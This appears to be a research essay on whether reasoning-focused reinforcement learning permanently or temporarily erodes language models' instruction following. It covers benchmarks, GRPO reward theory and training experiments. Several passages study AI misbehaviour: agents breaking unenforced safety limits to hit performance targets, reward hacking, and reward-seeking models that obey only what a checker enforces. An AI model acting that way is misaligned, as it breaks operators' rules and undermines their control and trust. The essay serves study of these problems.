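# Is the loss of instruction following after reasoning-focused reinforcement learning temporary or structural?

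## The loss of instruction following and the two explanations for it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training reinforces the correct attempts. Reasoning models solve much harder problems than conversational models do, but they are often worse at following instructions about length, format, language or limits on what the model may do. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is a temporary flaw in the training method or a lasting effect of rewarding correct answers. The answer bears on how much control people will have over more capable models.

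In a typical failure, a model is given a mathematics problem with the instruction "Answer with less than 500 words." It answers correctly but uses 900 words. The word limit comes from MathIF, a test of instruction following on mathematics problems that Fu, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025). In the four models whose errors they analyzed, correct answers that violated at least one constraint outnumbered correct answers that met every constraint.

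In this debate, instruction following (or compliance) means doing what the prompt asks about how to do a task or what to avoid, apart from getting the answer right. Steerability, the broader property that people care about, is how reliably a user or an operator can change a model's behaviour by instructing it. An operator is the person or company that deploys the model and sets its instructions, such as a bank that runs an assistant for its customers. Word limits matter little to the bank compared with an instruction never to move money without confirmation. It's an open question how well a model's compliance with word limits predicts its compliance with instructions like that one.

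### How developers make a reasoning model

Only some stages of a model's training directly teach it to follow instructions, so the order of the stages matters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one such order.

1. **Pretraining.** The network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. This yields a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?", to take an example from Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods.
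2. **Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning.** The model imitates worked solutions. The Qwen team took these from an earlier reasoning model and threw out solutions with wrong answers, obvious guesswork or heavy repetition. They also dropped problems that an ordinary model could solve without reasoning. They kept this stage short on purpose, to leave room for the next one.
3. **Reasoning RL.** The model makes many attempts at each problem, a checker scores them, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the attempts that beat the average of their group. Qwen3 needed only 3,995 problems for this. Over 170 training steps the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
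4. **Thinking mode fusion.** A second round of fine-tuning teaches the same model to answer both with and without a reasoning trace, the text it writes while thinking. The examples without a trace cover instruction following, translation, role-play and other everyday uses.
5. **General RL.** A last round of reinforcement learning covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring. Instruction following heads the team's list of targets, and they spell it out as requirements on content, format, length and structured output.

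Stage 3 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result passes a check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a nearly pure version of this stage. DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning and rewarded it only for answering correctly and placing its reasoning between designated tags. The reward therefore did not measure whether a response kept to a user's word limit.

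DeepSeek then built R1 with more stages, in roughly the pattern above. The final round of RL lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added general instruction data and rewards for human preference only in the last 400. It kept that part short because longer training against a learned preference score could lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. So a developer can't always train for compliance as long as for mathematics, at least where no reliable checker exists.

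The five-stage order is no longer the only one in use. Lambert describes a shift towards training separate specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and extensive RL, and then merging them by training a single student model to learn from all of them. He counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. For models made this way, it is more useful to ask whether the student still follows instructions as well as its most compliant teacher while it learns to reason from the others than to ask whether a later stage repairs the damage from an earlier one.

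### How researchers score compliance

Most of the numbers in the dispute come from tests of instructions that a short program can check. The standard test is IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues' *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as using no commas, writing everything in lower case, wrapping the output in JSON (a structured data format), or giving an exact number of bullet points. It leaves out requests like "write with a funny tone" because reasonable graders would disagree about them.

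The main figure reported is usually prompt-level strict accuracy, the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfies every instruction. If a model follows each of three instructions 90% of the time, independently, it passes the whole prompt only 73% of the time. Instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately, so it comes out higher. Both measures also have a loose version, which rechecks the response after removing asterisks used for bold type, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, so that a model doesn't fail for opening with "Sure, here it is:". GPT-4's responses in late 2023 scored 76.9% on the strictest of these four measures and 85.4% on the most lenient. MathIF similarly reports "hard accuracy", which requires a response to meet all the constraints in a prompt, and "soft accuracy", which is the share of constraints met.

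Multi-IF, by He, Jin and colleagues (2024), extends IFEval to multi-turn conversations. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that it contains 4,501 dialogues in eight languages. A user makes a request, adds a format rule, and then adds another change, and the final response has to satisfy all three. Some developers report the average over the three turns, as in the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) on a Portuguese-language model. Others report only the third turn, as in *VerIF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for instruction following. The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because the third turn has the most rules to follow.

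IFBench addresses a different weakness, overfitting to IFEval. By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, and Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most models had overfitted to its 25 types of instruction. They wrote 58 new types for IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 prompts from real users. Leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on the new test. If a developer reports that a late training stage restored IFEval scores, this is therefore weaker evidence that instruction following recovered than it seems, unless scores on IFBench or a similar test also rose.

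All of these tests are narrow compared with the instructions that matter to an operator, which include what tools a deployed model may use, what persona it should keep and what it must leave alone. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark assembled from industrial applications and open-source workflows, notes that real instructions to AI agents are long and full of conditions and tool specifications, which earlier tests overlooked. A program that counts commas also doesn't measure the quality of the answer. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small base model purely to satisfy checkable constraints, it reached 87.8% on IFEval but solved 15.3% of a set of school-level mathematics problems. The model had received no other post-training, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that a high compliance score doesn't guarantee a useful model.

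### The transient view

On the transient view, the loss comes from missing or badly ordered training stages, and it disappears when the developer adds the missing stages or fixes the order. Reasoning RL trains a model on mathematics and code, and long training on those weakens the skills it leaves out, such as instruction following.

DeepSeek expected two of R1's limitations to be temporary: weak structured output, meaning answers in a fixed machine-readable format, and the inability to use tools. It wrote that a training environment for these skills is "not hard to build" and concluded, "we believe the issue will be addressed in the next version." The forecast covered only these two skills, but the same reasoning extends easily to any instruction that a program can check.

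Later developers have treated the problem in much the same way, but with less optimism about what happens by default. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, warns that RL without explicit supervision of instruction following tends to produce "catastrophic forgetting" of rules in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill during training on a new one. Over half of the developer's agent tasks earned zero reward because the model broke one of those rules before any coding work was evaluated. The developer responded by adding data, generating extra requirements for each coding task and training on solutions that satisfied them. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) takes a similar view. It attributes part of the difficulty to rewards given for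 a whole attempt at once, and reports that corrections at the exact point of failure improved compliance inside the reasoning trace while leaving other skills largely intact.

### The structural view, strong and weak

On the structural view, outcome rewards favour solving the task over following instructions. Adding a training stage then addresses the loss but not its cause, because every further round of reasoning RL applies the same pressure. The structural view can refer to either of two claims, and the evidence bears on them very differently.

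The strong version of the structural explanation is that once outcome training lowers a model's compliance, no later stage can restore it to the level of a comparable conversational model. The weak version is that developers can restore compliance, but each time they must give up some reasoning performance or do more training.

The best-known wording is from Fu and colleagues, who write that their results point to "an inherent trade-off between the two abilities" and, in their conclusion, that "as models become more intelligent, they often become less controllable." Their position is closer to the weak version: simple interventions recover some obedience but make reasoning worse. The word "inherent" alone suggests the strong version, but the paper also calls for reasoning models that are more aware of instructions and for rethinking current training methods, which would make little sense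 if the damage were permanent.

The Qwen team reported a similar trade-off as developers. After the two late stages, their model did better on general tasks but slightly worse on the hardest mathematics and coding tests. They conjectured that training on a broader range of tasks had compromised its specialised abilities, and wrote that they "choose to accept this performance trade-off" for the sake of versatility. Their claim is weaker than Fu and colleagues' in one respect, because the late stages trained the model in many things besides instruction following and the Qwen team did not separate their effects.

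The weak structural view is right only if developers have to keep repairing instruction following, either because each extension of reasoning RL reopens the gap or because each new kind of instruction needs its own training. If a developer can build a good set of instruction-following tasks once and mix it into training from then on, the transient view is right. The Laguna developer's experience fits either view. The forgetting looks structural and the repair looks like ordinary engineering, and one model generation isn't enough to tell whether the repair work will grow.

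### Neutral and costly instructions

Some of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing neutral instructions from conflicting ones. A model can follow a neutral instruction without lowering its chance of solving the task or passing the check, whereas following a conflicting instruction lowers that chance. An instruction to end a solution with the phrase "Any other questions?" is neutral, or close to it. A strict word limit is neutral if the model may reason at length before answering briefly, but conflicting if the limit also cuts into the working that a hard problem needs.

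In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A recipe that strictly follows this rule is unusable. Many models prioritized the recipe, but models trained with instruction-following RL (IF-RL), which rewards responses for meeting the stated constraints, tended to prioritize the rule.

The stakes are higher with agents. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains 40 scenarios in which the system prompt sets legal, ethical or safety limits and the user's request ties success to a performance target, often one that a script measures. The agent works in a simulated business environment where it can reach the target by breaking a limit that nothing technically enforces. Format tests like IFEval hardly test this situation because most of their instructions are neutral by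 design, so an outcome reward gives the model no reason either to follow or to break them.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Both views predict that a model fresh from reasoning RL will follow instructions badly and that extra training will help at least somewhat, though the strong structural version predicts only partial help. Higher scores after a late training stage therefore do little to show which view is right. Four other observations would distinguish them better.

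1. **Whether reasoning RL alone causes the loss.** Either structural version requires that compliance fall when a developer takes one model and trains it with an outcome reward and nothing else. If the fall appears only in models that learned by imitating long solutions, the outcome reward is the wrong suspect. The transient view can live with either result, so this observation could sink the structural view but couldn't establish it.

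2. **Whether recovery costs reasoning.** The weak structural view predicts lower scores in mathematics and code after the repair, or a repair that developers must redo whenever they extend reasoning RL. The transient view predicts that a better recipe removes the cost. The cost may also fall somewhere that nobody is checking. When Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RL to an eight-billion-parameter conversational model, school-level mathematics barely moved (84.3% to 83.2%), while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how much a judge likes the model's answers, dropped from 33.5 to 21.3.

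3. **Whether recovery extends to instructions never trained on.** An operator's rules are mostly particular to that operator, and no developer can train on all of them in advance. *VerIF* offers some encouragement: training on five broad types of constraint improved most of the types in IFEval, including some outside the five. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is a reason for caution. If every new type needs its own data, the price recurs in just the way the weak structural view requires.

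4. **Whether recovered compliance survives costly instructions.** A model could obey every neutral instruction and still drop a rule as soon as the rule stands between it and a passing result. The structural view predicts this pattern wherever the reward for success outweighs the reward for obedience. On the transient view, training on conflicts of this kind should fix it as training on formats fixed formats, and the fix should hold in conflicts that the training never included.

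## What a reward for correct answers does to compliance, in theory

A reward for correct answers can affect compliance even though it doesn't measure whether a response follows instructions. The effect depends mostly on how often responses that follow an instruction earn the reward during training, compared with responses that break it. When following an instruction makes a correct answer less likely, training favours breaking the instruction, which supports the view that the loss is structural. This doesn't apply to other instructions, and even where it does apply, a developer can reverse the pressure by changing the reward.

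### How GRPO turns rewards into pressure

The usual algorithm for reasoning RL is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight, and a checker gives each response a reward r. GRPO then assigns each response an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If four of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

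The advantage applies to the whole response, and in the version that *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used to train a family of reasoning models, every token carries the same advantage. Training on a correct solution that runs 400 words over the user's limit therefore reinforces the excess words along with the algebra. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it skews training according to how hard each problem is. Leaving it out changes the size of a response's advantage but not its sign.

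### Compliance moves with its covariance with reward

Suppose that one training step multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + ηA, where η is a small step size. Real updates are messier than this, but the simplification makes the effect on compliance easy to calculate. Score compliance as 1 if a response follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The new compliance rate is the average of compliance × (1 + ηA), and since advantages average zero within a group, this gives:

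change in compliance rate = η × Cov(compliance, A)

Covariance is positive when two things tend to occur together and negative when one tends to occur without the other. The advantage is only a rescaled reward, so what matters for the direction is the covariance between compliance and reward. If p is the compliance rate, a is the success rate of compliant responses and b is the success rate of violating ones, then:

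Cov(compliance, r) = p(1 − p)(a − b)

Whether training raises or lowers compliance depends on the sign of a − b, the success rate of compliant responses minus that of violating ones. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model complies, affects only the strength of this pressure and is largest when the model complies half the time. If compliant responses succeed 25% of the time and violating ones 75%, the pressure on a model that complies 98% of the time is roughly a tenth of the pressure on one that complies 50% of the time, because the more compliant model rarely produces a violation for training to reinforce. In that case, a model that starts reasoning RL with very reliable compliance should lose it slowly at first, then faster as violations become common.

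*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a general version that doesn't need the simplification. It defines ω as the ratio of a response's probability after a training step to its probability before. For any fixed property of responses, the change in its average is exactly the covariance between ω and that property. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call it trait hitchhiking when training changes the frequency of a property that the reward doesn't target.

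They first tested the idea in a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality score determined each response's chance of reward, and each response either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative, though the reward function was the same throughout.

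The same paper reports a further experiment, which trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggestion, such as that another person had picked option D, and the reward depended only on the correct answer. When the suggestions in training were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions ended up having almost no effect on the model's answers to test questions. When they were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in some runs (one of three at 50%, and two of three at both 75% and 90%). A likely reason is that a guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so following the suggestion was better than guessing only when suggestions were right at least half the time. The Price equation accounted for the change closely, with a final error below 0.016.

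This is good evidence that a reward for correctness alone can instil or remove a habit, but it doesn't let us forecast how much compliance a model will lose in a given training run. Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as an accounting mechanism, since ω can only be calculated after the update. The simplified version makes a forecast by assuming that ω follows the advantage, but in a real network an update for one response also changes the probability of many responses that the model never sampled. Forecasting is also difficult because results vary between runs. Identical rewards produced a model that deferred to nearly every suggestion in one run and to almost none in another.

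### Prompts without instructions, neutral instructions and costly ones

Much of reasoning RL uses plain problems with no instruction about length, format or language. Compliance doesn't vary on these prompts, so training puts no direct pressure on it. Compliance on other prompts can still drift, because the same weights produce those responses. A habit of writing long solutions, learned on problems with no word limit, might carry over to problems that have one. The covariance argument doesn't predict the size or direction of this drift. There was almost no drift in Soubki and colleagues' control runs, which trained the same small model on arithmetic without any suggestions. The model learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly, and its susceptibility to wrong suggestions stayed near zero. Those runs lasted only 100 updates, so they are weak evidence about the much longer training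 of a commercial model.

For a neutral instruction, a equals b and the covariance is zero. In any single group of eight, the compliant responses may happen to be the correct ones or the wrong ones, but these chance differences should roughly cancel over many groups. So there is no reason to expect an outcome reward to systematically reduce compliance with an instruction like "end with the phrase 'Any other questions?'" If compliance with such instructions falls anyway during reasoning RL, the cause is probably drift through shared weights, and mixing some instruction-following data into training is a natural remedy.

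When following an instruction lowers the chance of reward, a is lower than b, the covariance is negative, and training pushes compliance down on every prompt that contains the instruction. But if the checker reads only the text inside a box, following an instruction to put the final answer in a box raises the chance of reward, and training on correctness will teach the model to obey it.

The same instruction can lower one model's accuracy and leave another's unchanged. A limit of 200 words of working may halve a weak model's success rate on a problem but make no difference to a stronger model that needs only 100. This supports the view that the loss is temporary, since greater ability could remove some of the conflict between following instructions and answering correctly. But developers tend to move to harder problems as models improve, and the limit may reduce success again on those.

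### A worked example

Take a prompt with a costly instruction and a group of eight responses. Four comply, and one of those is correct. Four violate the instruction, and three of those are correct. The advantages depend on what the developer rewards:

| Responses | Number | Advantage if correctness earns the reward | Advantage if only correct and compliant responses earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant and correct | 1 | +1 | +2.65 |
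| Compliant but wrong | 3 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Violating but correct | 3 | +1 | −0.38 |
| Violating and wrong | 1 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Mean of the four compliant responses | | −0.5 | +0.38 |
| Mean of the four violating responses | | +0.5 | −0.38 |

When the developer rewards only correctness, compliant responses have a mean advantage of −0.5 and non-compliant ones have +0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the compliance rate would fall from 50% to 47.5% in one step. When the developer rewards only responses that are both correct and compliant, the means become +0.38 and −0.38, and compliance rises. Because the algorithm, the prompt and the eight responses are the same in both cases, the pressure against compliance comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

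Participants in a LessWrong discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* made the same point about RL more broadly. One argued that RL rewards outcomes and so strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Another replied that rewarding outcomes alone is a common choice in designing rewards, not a property of RL, and that a reward could also depend on how the model reached the outcome.

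If the developer never changed the reward, compliance in the simplified setting would fall from 50% to 25% and stop there. Every correct response has the same advantage, so the proportions among correct responses never change. One in four of them complied at the start, so one in four would still comply at the end of training, when the model gives only correct responses. A real model could end up higher, because it may learn to solve the problem within the limit. It could also end up lower, because standard gradient updates change the probabilities of common responses faster than those of rare ones. A rare kind of correct response can therefore become rarer relative to a common kind that earns the same reward.

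Rewarding correctness and compliance together slows the improvement in correctness, as the weak structural view would lead one to expect. In this example, the share of correct responses still rises under the combined reward, but only 38% as fast as under the reward for correctness alone, because three correct solutions now count as failures. The model also learns nothing from groups without a success. If each response has a one-in-eight chance of being both correct and compliant, about 34% of groups of eight will contain no success. With a reward for correctness alone and an even chance of success, fewer than 1% will contain none.

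Part of this drawback is temporary. As the model learns to solve problems while complying, fewer groups are wasted and learning speeds up. The part that remains comes from problems the instruction makes impossible to solve. If a problem can't be solved in 100 words of working, a model that obeys a 100-word limit will fail it however the developer trains it. The user's request causes that lower score, so it would be odd to count it as a defect of the training. To support the structural view, training for compliance would have to make the model worse at problems that carry no such instruction. The covariance calculation doesn't imply that this happens, but it doesn't rule it out.

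A developer could instead keep the reward for correctness and subtract a penalty for violations, as Soubki and colleagues suggest for undesirable traits in general. In the example, violating the instruction raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, so if the penalty is below 0.5, violations still earn more reward on average and compliance keeps falling, only more slowly. A penalty that is large enough for instructions that slightly lower the success rate will be too small for instructions that lower it much more. This may matter for agents, where following an instruction can make success impossible.

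### When nobody can check the instruction

A defender of the structural view can accept all of this and reply that many instructions, such as "Don't give advice that a cautious lawyer would object to," can't be checked by a program the way a word limit can. If the developer can reward only what it can measure, it will reward correct answers and countable constraints, and the model will get worse at following the operator's other instructions.

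Economists have a standard model of this problem, published by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991. An employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays according to measured results. The employee works harder at each task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra effort. When the employer can't measure one of the tasks, a larger bonus for the others may draw effort away from it. For example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get less teaching of whatever the tests leave out.

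The result depends on an assumption that matters a great deal here, which is that effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. Suppose the employee's cost of putting effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one is:

½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂

The last two terms represent the satisfaction of doing the work, which leads the employee to put in some effort without any bonus, and k is how strongly the tasks compete. With k = 0.5 and no bonus, the employee puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 0.5 per unit of measured effort raises effort on the measured task to 1.33 and cuts effort on the unmeasured one to 0.33. With k = 0, the same bonus doesn't change effort on the unmeasured task.

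Neutral instructions correspond to k = 0. An instruction that nobody can check should survive a reward for correctness, apart from drift, if following it doesn't make correct answers harder to reach. The structural reply therefore applies more narrowly than it seems to. An outcome reward erodes compliance in a way that the developer can't easily correct only when an instruction both makes correct answers harder to reach and is hard to check. How many of an operator's instructions meet both conditions is an empirical question. Rules that limit what an agent may do seem the most likely to meet them, since they can block the shortest route to a result and a violation may leave no trace in the final output.

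The analogy with employees is loose in two respects. A language model doesn't tire, so its tasks can compete only for room in a response or for influence over shared weights. Developers can also expand what they measure, for example by using a second language model to judge whether a response followed a vague instruction, though the trained model may learn to score well with the judge without following the instruction. Soubki and colleagues' penalty has the same limitation, since it requires a score for the trait the developer wants to suppress.

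Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the bonus on the measured task, sometimes removing it, or giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. Few developers will stop rewarding correct mathematics, but training separate specialist models and merging them resembles the second remedy. Holmström and Milgrom's model also applies when compliance is the measured task. Pyatkin and colleagues found that judged answer quality dropped after IF-RL, which fits the same pattern because the training rewarded meeting countable constraints but not answer quality.

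### Why RL might leave old skills alone

The drift through shared weights remains, and here the transient view has some theory on its side. Wang and colleagues train in sequence: first on human preferences, then on instruction following, then on mathematics, code and software engineering. Instruction following comes before the reasoning stages, so the recipe works only if compliance survives them. They give four reasons to expect that RL in sequence causes little catastrophic forgetting:

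- The model generates its own training data. Old behaviours keep appearing in its responses as long as they remain useful or earn high reward, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the old examples vanish unless the developer replays them.
- RL raises expected reward and doesn't fit the model to an exact target text for each prompt. Knowledge that still helps to earn reward tends to persist, and when tasks share structure an update is more likely to generalize than to overwrite.
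- The rewards of different stages overlap, since they all favour better and more accurate output. A reduction in rambling, for example, helps nearly everywhere.
- The developers keep the prompts of different stages apart and order the stages from general to specialized. They removed mathematics and competitive programming from the preference stage, for instance.

The first two reasons protect behaviour that still earns reward. A mathematics stage without word limits doesn't reward compliance with them, so these reasons don't actively protect that compliance, although nothing pushes against it either. The fourth reason helps by separating prompts, but the ordering is meant to stop generic behaviour from overwriting specialized skills. Compliance is a generic behaviour that the model learned early, so it needs protection from being overwritten by specialized skills.

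Wang and colleagues note an exception to their third reason. Forgetting may still occur when the rewards of two stages conflict sharply, particularly if the prompts are similar. For example, one stage might favour concise answers and the other detailed working. The same conflict arises for compliance when following an instruction lowers the reward. Something similar happened in their own preference stage, which improved almost every score except IFEval. They attribute this mostly to overlap between their training prompts and IFEval's, and add that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict constraints. The reward in that stage was a learned preference score, so rewards other than checks for correct answers can also reduce compliance. They expect a stronger reward model that also recognizes strict constraints to reduce the problem.

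Other researchers have tried to explain why RL on a model's own responses disturbs old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal address this question in *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* (2026). *The Path Not Taken* proposes that the difference comes from how RL changes the weights. In this theory, a pull towards the model's current outputs, the geometry of the network and the limited precision of stored numbers together steer updates away from the principal weights that fine-tuning changes.

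The simplified setting also gives a reason why reinforcement learning would forget less than supervised fine-tuning. Training by reweighting ends with the model's original responses minus the wrong ones. Of all the ways to answer correctly every time, this one is closest to the original model in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because the solutions that the model imitates may come from another model with quite different habits. But the closest solution can still be bad for compliance, which falls from 50% to 25% in the worked example. The claim that reinforcement learning forgets less applies to behaviour that the new reward doesn't affect and doesn't extend to behaviour that it penalizes.

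There is also evidence that later training can damage behaviour it doesn't target. Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to train several models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, to behave safely, then fine-tuned them on school-level mathematics with a range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved further from their starting point in KL divergence, though larger models lost less. These results concern safety rather than format rules, but safe behaviour resembles compliance in that the mathematics data neither contained nor rewarded it.

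Their remedy is to prepare the model in advance. Ordinary RL maximizes average reward for the model as it is. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximizes the lowest average reward among all models within a given KL distance ρ, on the assumption that later training will end somewhere inside that region. For small distances this is approximately:

average reward − √(2ρ × variance of reward)

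The method therefore favours consistently good behaviour over behaviour that is good on average but occasionally fails. In one experiment, models trained on mathematics and then code kept 22% higher accuracy on mathematics when the first stage used FRPO instead of GRPO. If this carried over to compliance, a developer could make instruction following robust once, before reasoning RL, instead of repairing it after each round. That would support the transient view, at least for neutral instructions. Training would still discourage compliance with instructions that make correct answers less likely, and a long enough run could push the model outside any fixed region.

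### What varied training favours

Training on a wide variety of tasks and instructions is the obvious way to make compliance general, but the post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied RL also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts to score well, whatever the user or operator asked for. Testing this hypothesis requires a way to measure why a trait spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework is intended as a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

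The hypothesis about variety rests on how often the model practices each strategy. If a developer splits 10,000 updates evenly across 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn the tricks particular to each one. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10 chances per environment, which may be too few. A strategy that works everywhere gets practice from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows what such an argument has to assume. In each environment, the model being trained either reasons about reward first or goes straight to the task. Training strengthens whichever approach succeeds more often, and each approach improves with use. Both the tendency to use an approach and the skill at using it partly carry over to similar environments. With a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts more successful or improves much faster.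 With many environments, the carry-over adds up, so reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough.

This holds only if reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skill does. The post also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking approach, an assumption it calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter objected that if reward-seeking depends on the same local skills anyway, the extra reasoning adds work without any benefit, so the model shouldn't learn it. Another noted that arithmetic also works across many environments without being a form of reward-seeking, so generality alone can't identify the worrying strategies. Measurements are also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found an increase in reward-seeking, but vigji (2026), in *Does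 RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, couldn't reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model.

Following instructions is a strategy that works across environments if the rewards support it. When an instruction makes the task harder and the checker doesn't test compliance, seeking reward scores higher than obeying, and training on a variety of such environments should make disobedience more general. When the checker enforces every instruction, obeying and seeking reward score the same. The covariance between reward and the model's reason for complying is then zero, so training doesn't select between a model that follows instructions and one that follows whatever the checker enforces. The outcome would depend on which was more common at the start, which improves faster and which generalizes better. The two would behave differently only after training, when an operator gives an instruction that the model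 has reason to think nobody will check.

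## Controlled training experiments: does reasoning training cause the loss?

The most direct test is to train copies of one model in different ways and measure compliance with instructions before and after. In these experiments, training a model to imitate another model's long solutions usually reduced compliance more than RL did, though some of the loss disappeared with longer imitation training. RL with an outcome reward mostly caused small losses or none on tests of format instructions. But the training problems didn't include instructions that made a correct answer harder to reach, so the experiments didn't test the pressure that the structural view relies on most.

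### What MathIF measures

MathIF, which Fu and colleagues published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has 420 prompts. Ninety problems come from each of four collections, ranging from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions, and 60 come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Fu and colleagues wrote 15 constraints that a program can check, covering length, language and keywords, format, and how a response begins or ends. A third of the prompts carry one constraint, a third two and a third three.

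None of the 23 reasoning models tested did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of 50.71%, meaning that it met every constraint on about half of the prompts. Compliance was highest on the easiest problems. Most models also gave fewer correct answers when the constraints were added, but the size of the drop varied a lot. The share of correct answers fell from 52.86% to 31.67% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but only from 72.62% to 70.00% for the stronger Qwen3-32B.

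A survey of finished models can't isolate a cause, because the models differ in size, pretraining and every later stage of training. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by RL directly from a base model, had a hard accuracy of 15.47%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, reached 40.24% and also solved slightly more problems. Training in instruction following might explain the gap, but other differences between the two models might also explain it.

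Across the models in the survey, those that were better at mathematics generally followed instructions better. The published scores give a correlation of about +0.77 between accuracy on the plain problems and hard accuracy, so the survey doesn't show a trade-off across models. This doesn't prove that mathematics training improves compliance, since developers who are good at one kind of training may also be good at the other.

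### Training the same base model in different ways

Fu and colleagues therefore trained models themselves. They started from four Qwen2.5 base models: general versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and versions of both sizes that specialise in mathematics. The training data came from a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They compared three routes:

- **Fine-tuning only.** The model imitates long solutions written by QwQ-32B. They dropped solutions with wrong answers or more than 8,192 tokens of reasoning, which left 18,000.
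- **Fine-tuning, then RL.** The fine-tuned model goes on to GRPO with a reward for correct answers.
- **RL only.** The base model goes straight to GRPO. In one variant, it also earns a format reward of 0.1 for marking off its reasoning with special tags.

Their results for hard accuracy on MathIF, in percent, were:

| Training | General 1.5B | General 7B | Maths 1.5B | Maths 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
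| None (base model) | 10.00 | 15.95 | 9.28 | 9.76 |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.86 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 8.09 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 7.86 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 8.57 |
| RL only | 9.52 | 10.48 | 8.33 | 7.85 |
| RL only, with format reward | 10.95 | 14.52 | 7.62 | 7.86 |

The general 7B model changed most. Fine-tuning halved its compliance, and RL alone cut it by about a third. Adding a small format reward prevented most of the loss from RL, although the reward didn't measure whether the model followed a user's instructions. It may have helped by teaching the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. In the survey, models that didn't separate the two generally complied less than others of their size. The 7B model's average mathematics score rose from 13.59 to 24.80 with the format reward and to 28.39 without it. The weak structural view predicts this kind of trade-off, but in the two mathematics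 models the format reward made little difference to compliance or mathematics scores.

Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. With 420 prompts, a score of 10% has a sampling error of about three points either way. RL alone reduced the number of prompts on which the general 7B model complied from 67 to 44, which is probably more than chance. In each of the other three models, the number fell by between two and eight, which chance could easily explain. Fu and colleagues call the decline "slight but consistent", but the general 7B model accounts for 23 of the 37 prompts lost across the four models.

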